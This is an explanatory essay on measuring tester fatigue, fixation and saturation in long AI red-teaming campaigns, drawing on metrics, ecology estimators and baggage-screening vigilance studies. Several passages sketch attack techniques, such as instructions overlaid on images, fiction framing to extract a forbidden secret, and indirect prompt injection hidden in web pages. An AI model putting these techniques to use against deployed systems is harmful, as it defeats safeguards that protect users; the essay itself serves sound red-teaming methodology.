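# Tester fatigue and declining creativity in long AI red-teaming campaigns: working hours, rotation and well-being

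## How human red-teaming works and why its findings can dry up

Red-teaming an AI system means deliberately attacking it to find harmful or unintended behaviour before other people do. The name comes from US military war games, in which some American forces played the enemy. During the Cold War that enemy was the Soviet Union, which was associated with the colour red. Computer security specialists borrowed the term for staged break-ins, and AI developers borrowed it from them. AI red-teaming can still include attacks on the software around a model. But after the 2024 DEF CON hacking conference, the Georgetown research centre CSET reported in *Revisiting AI Red Teaming* (2024) that the term had widely become shorthand for "prompt-based adversarial testing". In these tests, a person writes to a language model and tries to get a response that its developer has ruled out.

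Red-teaming depends on new ideas, and one tester may have to keep producing them for hours, days or weeks. If new findings become rare towards the end, it is hard to tell whether the model is safer or the testers are worn out. CSET (2025) pointed out that red-teaming can prove that a weakness exists but cannot guarantee that none does.

### One cycle of the work

*AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) breaks the job into three parts. The tester assumes the persona of a possible adversary, invents a plan the adversary might use, and evaluates the output for harm. Between planning and evaluating, the tester converses with the model. Afterwards, the tester writes a report and starts again.

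The persona is often ugly, such as an online harasser, a sex trafficker or a terrorist. To play it convincingly, a tester may first have to study how such people behave, and playing the role can itself cause psychological strain. Other personas are innocent, such as Gillespie and colleagues' example of a user with a history of eating disorders who asks for dieting advice. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, by Microsoft's AI red team (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), calls the person the tester imitates the "actor", who may be an attacker or an ordinary user. The team thinks the same harmful content is probably a worse failure when an ordinary user encounters it by accident than when an attacker extracts it by trickery.

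Once the tester has a persona and a goal, they need an approach, which can be very simple. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe a model that accepted both text and images and usually refused typed requests for illegal content. When they instead sent malicious instructions overlaid on a picture, the model often complied.

The conversation is largely trial and error. When the model refuses, the tester rewords the request, adds an excuse for it, spreads it over several turns, or drops the idea and tries another. When the target is an agent (a system that browses the web, sends email or edits files on a user's behalf), the tester may not address it directly, but instead hide instructions in a web page or message that the agent will read during its task. This is called indirect prompt injection, and it takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot.

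Judging a model's responses can also be hard. In *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, written for Scale AI, a company that sells such testing, Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026) advise teams to agree on what counts as a violation before they start, because the same security tool can protect a network or break into one. They also want cybersecurity experts to decide whether what a model has built is dangerous. Language models can do some of the scoring. In the experience of Bullwinkel and colleagues, they score hate speech and explicit sexual content well enough but are less reliable in medicine, cybersecurity or weapons science.

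Documentation takes time because language models give varying answers to the same prompt, so one bad answer might be a fluke. At DEF CON in 2024, the organisers of a public red-teaming event required participants to show that their inputs were statistically likely to produce bad outputs, and a team of judges worked through the whole weekend to assess the reports by hand. When Bullwinkel and colleagues tested an image generator for gender bias, they sent each prompt 50 times and themselves labelled the people in the pictures. Testers therefore spend a good part of each hour checking and writing up results, which affects any measure of findings per hour.

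### Who does it, and why people still do

Some testers are employees of the company that makes the system. They may belong to a dedicated red team or do the work as part of a legal or trust-and-safety job. Their jobs are secure, although Gillespie and colleagues note that they may not be able to refuse an assignment. Developers also hire contractors through data-work vendors, often overseas, and recruit crowdworkers, who do piecemeal paid tasks online. Early in the development of its models, Anthropic enlisted several hundred untrained crowdworkers and told them to "make the AI behave badly". The same people wrote the attacks and judged the answers. The company released 38,961 of those attacks as a public data set, according to *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, a 2024 survey of industry practice by Feffer, Sinha and colleagues.

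Invited experts cover particular subjects. OpenAI asked more than 50 of them to test GPT-4 before its release in March 2023. Other testers volunteer or compete for prizes. More than 2,000 people took part at DEF CON in 2023, some of them novices with no programming knowledge. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes a later contest hosted by the security company Gray Swan. Over 400 participants made more than 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models, and at least one attempt succeeded against each model. Good testers can come from unexpected professions. The best performer on Gray Swan's original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne, its chief executive Matt Fredrikson told Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*.

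Feffer and colleagues found that organisers gave crowdworkers and event volunteers a fixed amount of time, per person or per task, while subject experts had more open-ended engagements with fewer limits. A volunteer at a conference and a specialist several weeks into a contract could both run short of ideas, but not necessarily for the same reason.

Automated attackers, usually language models, now do part of this work by generating and trying attacks without a person writing each one. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's automated attacker found more working attacks than human testers had in one set of prompt-injection scenarios. It adds that people may still find scenarios or classes of attack that the program missed.

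People also remain in the loop because someone has to decide what counts as a failure, and CSET observed in 2024 that an automation framework cannot do this for its users. Expertise is another reason. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) relied on automatic scoring, but its limitations section acknowledges that human evaluation would have been better and that some of the harms need a specialist to recognise them. In *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*, Microsoft announced a network of outside researchers and regional experts, saying that no single internal team can fully replicate their knowledge of languages, places and technical fields. The usual arrangement therefore combines people and automation, which *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) describes as machine precision under human oversight.

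The pool of people able and willing to attack the leading systems has shrunk. Fredrikson told Kahn that in 2024 clever testers could usually break even the best-guarded chatbots within about a day. Models have since become much more robust and the tests more technical, so a team that exhausts a good tester may struggle to find another.

### What to count

A *campaign* is a whole red-teaming effort on one system, made up of many sessions over days, weeks or months. A *session* is one continuous stretch of attack work by one tester. An *attack strategy* is the general idea behind an attack, and many differently worded prompts can share it. Microsoft's team similarly distinguishes a technique, meaning a method such as a jailbreak, from a procedure, the exact steps that reproduce one attack.

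Many different prompts can use the same strategy. Suppose a publisher runs a chatbot that talks about its books but must never reveal the murderer in its new detective novel. A tester asks for a letter in which the murderer confesses to a sister, and the chatbot writes one, signed with the right name. The tester then asks for a diary entry, a deathbed speech, a ballad and so on, until twenty different prompts have each produced the name. All twenty work because the chatbot will put into fiction what it will not state outright, so they count as one strategy. Asking about the suspects one at a time, and noting the only one the chatbot would not clear, would be a second strategy. Posing as a proofreader with a query about the last chapter would be a third, even if it worked only once.

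*Breadth* is the number of different attack strategies and kinds of harm that a campaign finds, as opposed to the number of successful prompts. *Yield* brings in time:

yield = distinct successful attack strategies ÷ tester-hours

If the twenty fiction prompts took four hours, the yield was one strategy in four hours, or 0.25 an hour, regardless of the number of prompts. A colleague who spent four hours on three successful prompts, each based on a different idea, had a yield of 0.75. Over a whole campaign, a strategy counts only once, when somebody first finds it. Yield can therefore fall even when every tester is working as well as on the first day, because the obvious strategies have already been found.

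Deciding what counts as a separate strategy takes some judgement. One team might count the ballad and the letter as one strategy, while another might count them as two because verse gets past the chatbot's safeguards differently. Either rule works for tracking a trend, as long as the team applies it throughout the campaign.

Counting successful prompts is easier, but it rewards testers for repeating themselves. Feffer and colleagues mention testers with limited time who kept returning to the same area of risk because harmful outputs were easy to get there, and neglected other areas. Their counts of successful prompts would have looked good. Automated attackers pose the same problem because a program can score well while repeating itself. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) therefore argues for tracking the distribution of attacks alongside their success rate.

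### Four reasons for a falling yield

Suppose a campaign finds a dozen strategies in its first week and one in its fifth. The drop could have any of four different causes.

The testers may be tired. *Fatigue* here means a loss of performance or willingness that is caused by time spent working and reversed by rest. A tired tester trying to get the murderer's name from the publisher's chatbot may know other ways to get it but still give up at the first refusal. The remedy is rest, such as a break, a shorter day or time off the campaign.

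Rest will not help a tester with *fixation*, the tendency to stay with ideas that have already worked or come to mind and overlook new ones. After a weekend off, a tester who succeeded by asking the chatbot for a confession letter may simply try the same request as a sonnet. The remedy is to change the task or the tester, because someone who never saw the confession letter succeed has less reason to keep writing variations on it.

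Findings may also dry up because little remains for the team to find. *Saturation* is the stage at which a team has found most of the strategies it can, so new ones become rare however alert and flexible the testers are. The sensible response is to stop and use the hours to test another system or another kind of harm. Saturation doesn't show that the model is safe, however, because other testers might still find new strategies. A team of English speakers may have run out of new ideas and still have missed what a Hindi speaker would try in the first ten minutes.

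Finally, findings may dry up because the model has changed. Developers often repair a system while people are still attacking it, and Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend "break-fix cycles", which alternate rounds of attack and repair until the system withstands a wide range of attacks. The turnaround can be quick. SecureBio, a group that assesses biological risks, received early access to an OpenAI model on October 26, 2026, and delivered preliminary findings four days later. It reports in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) that an early variant without its external filters rarely refused requests in a test about evading safety screening. After OpenAI heard of this, it supplied an updated variant that refused all of them. SecureBio mostly ran set tests, but human testers who return to a repaired model also find that their earlier strategies no longer work. A drop in findings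 is then what the developer hoped for. A team that wants to continue has to search harder, by spending more hours on each strategy, using more specialised testers, or combining methods that fail on their own.

More than one of these can be true at once. If the publisher stops its chatbot from writing any fiction about the novel, all twenty of a fixated tester's prompts will stop working overnight, and the sudden run of failures in the log will make the model look well defended. Yet a colleague with the proofreader idea might get the name that afternoon. A manager can't tell from the yield alone whether the model is well defended or the tester is stuck. One who guesses wrong may send testers home when they only needed a different assignment, or end the campaign when different testers could have found more.

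## Telling tired testers from a hardened model

A good log makes a falling yield easier to explain. To check some explanations, the team also needs testers who are new to the campaign and a copy of the model from the start of the campaign.

### What to log

For every attempt, successful or not, the log should record the tester, the time since the session began, the tester's total hours on the campaign, the model version, the attack strategy and whether the attack worked. If the log leaves out failed attempts, a tester who gave up after two refusals looks the same as one who tried forty different ideas and found nothing.

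Automated systems already store much of this. The platform in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) records the prompt, response, score, timing, model identifier and strategy for each attack. A human team must also record who wrote each prompt and how long that person had been working.

Testers' working hours are hard to reconstruct later. For *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a test of Anthropic's defences against jailbreaks, the researchers had to estimate how long people had spent attacking. They divided the activity logs into blocks of time, counted the blocks in which a tester had sent queries, and adjusted the block length until the total roughly matched the hours testers reported in a survey. They warn that the survey answers may have been too high. Such an estimate may be adequate for a campaign total, but it can't show whether a tester's fifth hour was worse than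 their first.

### Why the success rate misleads

The usual statistic in red-teaming is the attack success rate, the share of attacks that a judge (a person or a program) counts as successful. Like a plain count of successful prompts, it rewards repetition. If the tester with the twenty fiction prompts had sent 25 prompts in all, and the colleague with three different ideas had sent 30, their success rates would be 80% and 10%, even though the colleague had the higher yield.

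Attacks can become less varied even when the target model has not been hardened, and their success rate can rise at the same time. In *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) trained a language model to attack another model and rewarded it only for success. In one run, the target stayed the same for all 24 rounds of training. The share of attacks that worked rose from about 4% to 67%, while the variety of the attacks, measured by how far apart their texts were in meaning, fell to 52% of its starting level. When the target was also learning to resist, variety took longer to fall but ended almost as low, at 55%. There was only one run of each kind, and the attacker was a program trained on reward, so human testers may behave differently.

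Persistence inflates the rate as well. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that many studies count a harmful request as a success if any one of many tries works. If each try has a chance *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* tries is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*

An attempt with a 1% chance of success, repeated 392 times, succeeds at least once about 98% of the time. In one study, a small Llama 2 model, set to give more random answers, received 160 plain requests 50 times each, with no trick added. At least one answer counted as a success for 83% of the requests. In an earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreak methods had scored 88% on the same model with about as many tries, and most of the others had scored below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are only roughly comparable. Even so, a team's success rate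 could rise because its testers start resending refused prompts, even if nobody has a new idea.

The judge can also make two equally safe versions of a model look different. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which half the attacks on each of two systems succeed and the judge classifies about 80% of the answers from each correctly. The measured success rates are 46% and 60%, because the judge makes different kinds of mistake on the two systems, counting more failed attacks as successes on the second. If the two systems were a model before and after a patch, a manager would see an improvement or a setback that had not happened. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026), which used a language model as its judge, acknowledges that a different judge could have produced completely different success rates.

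It therefore makes sense to have people check a sample of the judge's decisions separately for each model version, without knowing which version they are looking at. Chouldechova and colleagues found that errors of this kind often can't be corrected later unless the original logs were very detailed.

Some researchers already report several measures side by side. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) reports a "discovery rate", the number of unique, validated vulnerabilities found per unit of time, which is close to yield as used here. It separately reports how many of six threat categories the attacks covered, which is one part of breadth.

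### Meta's count of prompts per hour

Meta published an early measure of human red-teaming over time in *Llama 2* (2023), its technical report on the language models. More than 350 people, including employees, contract workers and outside vendors, took part in a series of exercises. Meta ran further rounds over several months as it improved the models. For each round it calculated γ (gamma), the average number of prompts per person per hour that drew a violating response. A lower γ meant a more robust model. For the 7-billion-parameter model, γ fell from 1.8 to 0.45 over several rounds.

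That is a fall to a quarter, which Meta treated as a gain in robustness. The model probably improved, but γ alone can't show by how much. γ would have fallen to a quarter if the model had become four times as hard to break and the testers had stayed as good, but also if the model had become twice as hard to break and the testers' output had halved. Meta did not say whether the same people took part in each round, so the later teams could have been staler, fresher or more skilled than the first.

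Another difficulty is that γ counts prompts, not strategies. One of Meta's testers called creative-writing requests, such as songs and stories, "a reliable way" to get early models to produce content they otherwise withheld. Every song and story that worked would have added to γ. Once Meta had trained the model against that trick, γ could have dropped steeply even if most other strategies still worked.

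Meta also measured how many of the prompts that had broken earlier versions still worked on each new one. On average, the new version rejected 90% of them. These prompts were already written, so the result did not depend on how tired the testers were, which makes it better evidence that the model had changed. It probably overstates the change, though, because Meta trained the models on data from these exercises, and a model may learn to refuse the prompts it was trained on but still be broken by new ones.

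Later measures use stricter definitions of a finding. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) counts only "high-risk" vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that get adequate answers to more than five of eight harmful questions. It reports both the number discovered per thousand queries and the average hours per discovery. The two figures are more informative together. If discoveries per thousand queries hold steady while the hours per discovery double, the testers are sending queries more slowly. They may be tired, or they may be writing longer and more careful prompts, and it should be possible to tell which from the log. If both measures get worse, the cause could still be the testers or the model.

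Time to a first success has the same weakness. Computer Weekly reported that the time red-teamers at the UK AI Security Institute needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over several generations of models. A universal jailbreak is a method that defeats a model's safeguards across many kinds of request. The increase understates the models' improvement if the testers became more skilled in the meantime, and overstates it if they had become less inventive.

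### Comparing fresh testers with veterans

A team can separate the model's effect from the testers' directly by varying one at a time. This requires the original model and people who have not worked on the campaign. Each person tests for ten hours and is scored on the number of distinct strategies that work for them, including any found earlier in the campaign. If only new discoveries counted, the veterans would score badly just because they had already found the easy ones.

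The following numbers are invented. Each is the average per tester.

| | Original model | Patched model |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh testers | 6 | 3 |
| Veterans | 4 | 2 |

The campaign itself would have produced only two of these figures. It began with fresh testers on the original model, who found 6, and ended with veterans on the patched model, who found 2. The other two show where the loss came from. Patching cut the score by half, from 6 to 3 for fresh testers and from 4 to 2 for veterans. Veterans found two thirds as many strategies as fresh testers on either version. The two effects multiply:

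6 × 1/2 × 2/3 = 2

The patch made the model twice as hard to break, but a manager who attributed the whole drop to the patch would think the model was three times as hard to break.

Real results may not divide so neatly, because veterans remember what used to work, which helps them much more on the original model than on the patched one. Suppose they found 8 on the original model and still only 2 on the patched one. The patch would then have cut their score to a quarter but the fresh testers' score to a half, so no single figure would describe its effect. The team should report all four numbers and say that the patch mainly stopped tricks the veterans already knew.

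The fresh testers also have to be similar to the veterans as they were when the campaign began. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a red team's make-up, its instructions and the number of attack rounds can significantly change what it finds. Newly hired security engineers would be a poor comparison for veteran crowdworkers. The best arrangement is to recruit everyone together and choose at random who starts in the first week and who waits. The fresh testers should get the original instructions and see none of the campaign's findings. Nobody should know which version of the model they are attacking, and each fresh tester should attack only one, because after ten hours on the first they are no longer fresh for the second.

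### Testing for fatigue, fixation and practice

If the veterans do worse than fresh testers, the cause could be fatigue, which by definition rest cures, or fixation, which it doesn't. To find out which, the team could split the veterans at random into three groups. One would take a week off and then repeat the test on the same harm. Another would go straight on to a new harm without a rest. The third should repeat the original test with neither change, to show how much testers improve just from taking the test twice.

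Suppose the veterans who found 4 strategies on the original model find 6 after their week off, as many as the fresh testers, while the third group still finds 4. Fatigue would then explain the gap. If the rested group also stays at 4, fatigue is unlikely to be the cause, or at least not fatigue that a week off can cure.

The new harm needs its own group of fresh testers, because it may be easier to elicit than the old one. For example, getting the publisher's chatbot to insult its readers may be easier than getting it to reveal the murderer's name. If fresh testers find 9 ways to get the insults and the unrested veterans also find 9, the veterans were probably fixated on ideas that belonged to the old task. If the veterans find 6, they are still at two thirds of the fresh testers' level, so switching harms has not helped. They may be tired, or they may have carried their habits over to the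 new task.

A change of task can also relieve a tester's boredom, and the result would look like a cure for fixation. The record of failed attempts can help tell the two apart. A fixated tester would probably keep trying the same few ideas at the usual pace, while a tired or bored one would probably send fewer prompts and give up sooner. These expectations follow from the definitions rather than from a study of red-teamers.

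Skill gained with practice can hide both fatigue and fixation. Suppose veterans find 6 strategies on the original model, the same number as fresh testers, but find 9 after a week off. Practice had made them 50% more productive than fresh testers, but fatigue had cancelled out the gain. Skill can hide fixation in the same way, when veterans only match fresh testers on the old harm but easily beat them on a new one. Comparing veterans with fresh testers therefore tends to understate how much the veterans have lost.

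An easier check is to use the times in the log to see how yield changes over a day. A tester's skill probably changes little between the second and seventh hours, so if yield drops during the day and recovers by the next morning, fatigue is a likely cause. But people also tend to try their most obvious ideas first, which would raise yield in the early hours even if nobody tired. Starting some testers on a new target in the morning and others in the afternoon separates the effect of the time of day from the effect of time spent on the target.

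### Estimating how much is left to find

A team could also be running out of new strategies to find. Two formulas long familiar to ecologists can estimate how close it is to that point. For a butterfly survey, one estimates the probability that the next butterfly caught will belong to a new species, and the other estimates how many species the traps have missed. In red-teaming, each successful attack counts as a butterfly and its strategy as the species.

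Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good developed an answer to the first question in their work on German ciphers during the Second World War. The Good–Turing estimate is

chance that the next success is new ≈ *f*₁ ÷ *n*

where *n* is the number of successes so far and *f*₁ is the number of strategies that have appeared exactly once. If a team has 200 successes and 20 of its strategies have appeared once, the chance is 20/200, or 10%. To see why this works, take one success out of the log and check whether its strategy appears anywhere else. If it doesn't, that success would have been new to a team that had only the rest of the log. Repeat this for all 200 successes, and 20 of them turn out to be new.

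Multiplying the chance that a success is new by the number of successes per hour gives the expected rate of new strategies. A team with five successes an hour and a 10% chance that each is new should find a new strategy about every two hours. If the team has fewer successes per hour but the 10% holds, the likely cause is fatigue or a better-defended model, not saturation.

The second formula, Chao1, estimates the total number of strategies:

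total ≈ *S* + *f*₁² ÷ (2 × *f*₂)

*S* is the number of strategies found so far, and *f*₂ is the number that have appeared exactly twice. If testers have found 60 strategies, 20 of them once and 10 of them twice, the estimated total is 60 + 400/20 = 80, so about 20 would still be missing. This estimate is meant as a minimum, because any number of extremely rare strategies could exist without appearing in the log.

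A quarter of the strategies can be missing while only a tenth of the next successes should be new, because the missing strategies are rarer than the ones already found. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (2026) draws the same distinction for software, between how many defects remain and how likely a user is to meet one. It also requires a record of every encounter, because a list with one entry per bug can't be used for this estimate. Red teams often keep only one entry per strategy. If a team deletes duplicates from its log of 60 strategies, each strategy appears once, and the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next success is new becomes 60/60, or 100%.

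*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied both formulas to fuzzing, in which a program feeds huge numbers of altered inputs to software to find faults. Böhme ran a fuzzer on an image-processing library for a week and counted the different paths it found through the code. After 12 hours, 447 paths had appeared exactly once among 63.6 million inputs, which implied a new path about every 96 seconds. By 24 hours, the expected wait had risen to 15 minutes. Yet the last new path was almost 18 minutes old at 12 hours and only 31 seconds old at 24 hours, which wrongly suggested that the search was speeding up. The time since a red team's last finding is an equally poor reason for ending a campaign.

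Chao1 was less steady in the same test. Böhme's figures imply an estimated total of about 6,400 paths after 12 hours and about 5,200 after 24. By the end of the week the fuzzer had found 5,392, more than the second estimate. Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues (2023), in *Reachable Coverage*, tested this family of estimators on other software and found that such "false peaks" were common, and that testing kept reaching new code after passing the predicted total. A team that has found 78 of an estimated 80 strategies may therefore have more than two left to find.

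### When testers repeat themselves

Both formulas assume that each success is an independent draw, as if the team picked a strategy at random every time. But testers don't choose at random. One who has just succeeded with a confession letter will probably try something similar next, such as a diary. Later sections cover what researchers have observed of this habit, but its effect on the estimates can be calculated without those observations.

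*Just Wing It* (Pananjady, Muthukumar and Thangaraj, 2024) analyses sequences that tend to stay in the same state. In an example adapted from the paper, 1,000 strategies all work equally well, and a tester sticks with the current one nine times out of ten and otherwise picks another at random. In 200 successes the tester will go through about 20 strategies, using most of them several times in a row. Only about two will appear exactly once, so Good–Turing estimates the unseen share at 2/200, or 1%, when it is actually 98%. Even if the tester never changes this habit, about one in ten of the next successes will use a new strategy.

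Fixation can thus look like saturation. If a team keeps reusing a few patterns, few strategies will appear only once in its log, and the formulas will suggest that little is left to find. Comparing the team's results with those of fresh testers on the same model version is a check on this. If the estimate is 1% from the veterans' log and 15% from the fresh testers' log, the veterans have probably run out of ideas while the model still has weaknesses they haven't found.

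Pananjady and colleagues' own remedy is to take out a success along with the successes around it, rather than that success alone, before searching the rest for its strategy. That way, a run of near-identical attacks no longer counts as evidence that the strategy is common.

Teams can also count how many testers used each strategy instead of how many successes it produced. Suppose eight testers produced the 200 successes, and of the 60 strategies, 30 were used by only one tester and 10 by exactly two. A version of the formula called Chao2, which Liyanage and colleagues describe, then gives 60 + (7/8) × 30²/(2 × 10), or about 99 strategies, compared with 80 from the count of successes. *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (2025) proposes changing the unit in this way to test whether an estimate is reliable. A gap between 80 and 99 suggests that repetition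 made the first estimate too low. The testers must work separately, though, because if they share tips, the same strategies will appear in several people's logs and the new estimate will also be too low.

Dependence can also make the estimate too high. *Dependency aware Residual Risk Analysis* (2026) found that Good–Turing considerably overestimated the remaining risk in software, because parts of a program run together and are not separate discoveries. Something similar could happen in red-teaming if one unusual attack received five strategy labels and each was counted as a strategy seen once.

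Testers also learn. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) calls the equivalent problem in fuzzers "adaptive bias", where the chance of finding a particular error rises as the fuzzer builds on earlier results. In the 2018 test, a forecast made after ten minutes was that the fuzzer would reach 71.7% of the code by the fifteenth minute, but it reached 83.3%. Likewise, a human tester who suddenly understands how a safeguard works may find five new strategies in an afternoon that no formula predicted.

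Even a careful count covers only what testers like these could find. Böhme notes the same limit in fuzzing, where estimates apply only to inputs that the particular fuzzer can generate. The team also has to restart the count with each new model version, because every patch changes which strategies work.

### Disputed labels and small numbers

All these measures depend on how someone groups attacks into strategies. Suppose a second person reviews the same 200 successes and decides that ten of the strategies seen once are really variations on common ones. The team now has 50 strategies, 10 of them seen once and 10 seen twice. Good–Turing drops from 10% to 5%, and Chao1 drops from 80 to 55, which leaves 5 strategies to find instead of 20, even though the attacks are the same.

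Two people should therefore label a sample independently and discuss their disagreements before anyone labels the rest. If they can't agree, the team can calculate the results under both sets of labels and see whether its decision would change. The labellers should not know which tester or model version an attack came from. They should also work through the log in shuffled order, because a labeller who becomes stricter about what counts as new would otherwise make the later attacks seem less original.

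Raters' agreement on whether an attack succeeded also needs checking. In a separate safety evaluation of Llama 2 and its rivals, Meta had three people rate each answer, and they agreed less on batches from models that often broke the rules. Scores for an early, weak version may therefore be less reliable than scores for a later one.

Counting labels can hide a loss of variety, even when the labels are applied consistently. In one of Tava's earlier runs, the attacks became more evenly spread across the broad families of strategy, but within each family, attacks with the same goal grew more alike. The average distance between them fell from 0.208 to 0.130. Besides counting the labels, it helps to read some of the prompts under each one or measure how similar they are.

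The counts also vary by chance. If discoveries arrive at random, a count typically varies by about its square root, so a tester who finds 6 strategies in one window could easily find 4 in the next. Testing one person in each cell of the earlier table would therefore prove nothing. With ten per cell, the totals on the original model would be 60 for fresh testers and 40 for veterans. That difference of 20 is about twice what chance alone would typically produce, which is suggestive but not conclusive. Real testers also differ in ability, so the true uncertainty is larger. Filling all four cells would take 400 hours of testing.

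When successes are very rare, the time until the first one can be more informative than a count. The difficulty is what to do with testers who never succeed. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) uses a method from medical statistics, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, to measure how many strategies it takes to produce a first jailbreak, and the same method works with hours. Imagine five testers. Three have their first success after 2, 3 and 5 hours. A fourth leaves for a meeting after 4 hours without one, and the fifth reaches the ten-hour limit without one. Each time somebody succeeds, the method multiplies the share still waiting by the fraction of the remaining testers who did not succeed:

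4/5 × 3/4 × 1/2 = 0.3

The last fraction is 1/2 because only two testers were still working at hour 5. An estimated 30% of such testers would still not have succeeded after five hours. Averaging only the three successes would give 3.3 hours and make the model look easier to break than it is.

The method works as long as people stop for reasons unrelated to their chances of success, such as a meeting. Testers who stop because they are exhausted and getting nowhere would probably have taken the longest to succeed, so losing them makes the team look faster than it is. A test for fatigue should give everyone the same time limit and record why anyone stopped early.

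## How attention and invention change over hours of work

A red-teamer has to invent attacks and notice when they work. Success isn't always obvious, since a model may refuse in its first sentence and supply half of the forbidden answer four paragraphs later. Psychologists have mostly studied these two abilities separately and found different results for each. Their evidence comes from laboratory tasks and other jobs, such as airport security and government hacking, rather than from AI red-teaming.

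### Watching for rare events

The classic evidence that attention fades comes from the British psychologist Norman Mackworth, who wanted to know why wartime radar operators missed signals. In experiments he published in 1948, people watched a pointer move round a clock face in equal steps and reported the rare double steps. They began to miss more of these after 10 to 15 minutes, and misses levelled off after half an hour. Short breaks restored performance, while a second task, such as listening for a telephone, made it worse.

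Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. Buser's doctoral thesis, *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (2023), reports that it often appears after 15 to 20 minutes. People detect fewer signals, raise more false alarms and react more slowly. One explanation is that monotony lets attention drift. Another, which Buser considers better supported, is that the task gradually uses up a limited supply of attention.

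Red-teaming differs from the clock test in ways that should help a tester stay alert. Someone watching the clock has nothing to do between jumps and can miss one by looking away for a second. A red-teamer writes the prompts, reads the answers at their own pace and can scroll back. Airport screeners, whose work falls somewhere in between, search cluttered X-ray images for many kinds of weapon and have to declare every bag clear or suspect, much as a red-teamer has to judge every answer.

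### Seeing less or reporting less

If a screener finds fewer weapons late in a session, they may have become worse at telling weapons from harmless objects. Or they may see as well as before but want more evidence before they raise the alarm. Signal detection theory separates the two by using the hit rate *H*, the share of real threats that the screener reports, and the false alarm rate *F*, the share of harmless bags that the screener reports:

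*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

Here *d′* is sensitivity, the ability to tell the two kinds of bag apart. The function *z* converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 16% becomes −1.

Suppose a red-teamer in the first hour of a session flags 84% of a model's harmful answers and, by mistake, 16% of its harmless ones. Sensitivity is the z-score of the first rate minus the z-score of the second, or 1 − (−1) = 2. In the fourth hour the tester flags 69% of the harmful answers and 7% of the harmless ones, which gives 0.5 − (−1.5), again 2. The tester now misses almost twice as many harmful answers. They can still tell harmful answers from harmless ones just as well, but they have become less willing to flag. A reminder of what counts as a violation, or a second reader, might help more than a rest.

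Classic vigilance tasks tend to show a loss of sensitivity, but X-ray screeners look more like the invented tester. Buser cites a 2007 study by Ghylin and colleagues in which screeners worked through four one-hour blocks. In the fourth hour, they responded faster and reported less often than in the first, with fewer hits and fewer false alarms, but their sensitivity had not fallen.

### An hour at the X-ray screen

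Under European rules, airport screeners "shall normally not spend more than 20 minutes continuously reviewing images" and must then stop reviewing images for at least ten minutes, according to *Science Security* (2018), the newsletter of the Swiss research centre CASRA. Buser, relying on a conversation with an airport security expert, thinks the limit probably came from laboratory vigilance studies and not from research on baggage. Some airports now have a practical reason to want longer sessions, because they screen bags from remote rooms and lose time when staff rotate to and from the checkpoint.

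Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2020), in *Why stop after 20 minutes?*, tested the 20-minute limit on 71 professional screeners. Each completed a simulated one-hour screening test twice, three to five weeks apart. One group took a ten-minute break after every 20 minutes, and the other worked straight through. Half of the bags in one test contained a gun, a knife or a bomb, compared with one in eight in the other.

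The researchers divided the 864 images into twelve five-minute blocks and varied their order between people, so that a difficult batch would not look like a decline in performance. They scored only the first 24 images in each block, which everyone had time to finish, so that they could compare fast and slow screeners on the same images.

Performance did not fall over the hour in either group. Sensitivity rose slightly between the first 20 minutes and the second, perhaps because people were warming up, although time accounted for only about 5% of the variation. Breaks had no detectable effect on hits or false alarms, but screeners who worked without them reported more distress. The difference between the groups accounted for about 12% of the variation in distress.

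That is good evidence against a steep drop after 20 minutes, but 71 people are too few to rule out a small benefit from breaks. Missing a simulated bomb also has no real consequences. Buser suggests that the extra distress could affect performance in the long run, which a one-hour test would not reveal.

Comparing common and rare threats may matter more to red teams than comparing breaks. When threats were rare, screeners reported a smaller share of them and raised fewer false alarms. The researchers had told them beforehand how common threats would be, but their habits changed only as they worked through the first 20 minutes of images.

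Measured by *d′*, the screeners even seemed to become better at spotting threats when there were fewer to spot. The researchers found this implausible. *d′* assumes that threatening bags vary as much as harmless ones in how suspicious they look, so they used a measure without that assumption:

*d*ₐ = √(2 ÷ (1 + *s*²)) × (*z*(*H*) − *s* × *z*(*F*))

The number *s* is the ratio of the spread of the harmless bags to the spread of the threatening ones. If the two spreads are equal, *s* is 1 and the formula reduces to *d′*. The researchers estimated *s* at 0.65 and concluded that the rarity of threats had changed the screeners' readiness to raise the alarm rather than their eyesight.

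Something similar could happen late in a red-teaming campaign. As patches make harmful answers rarer, a tester who has just read sixty refusals may pass over a half-harmful answer that they would have flagged in the first week. The team would then record fewer harmful answers even if nobody was tired, and would think the model was safer than it was. This extrapolates from baggage screening to text, but a team could check it by having someone reread a sample of the late answers.

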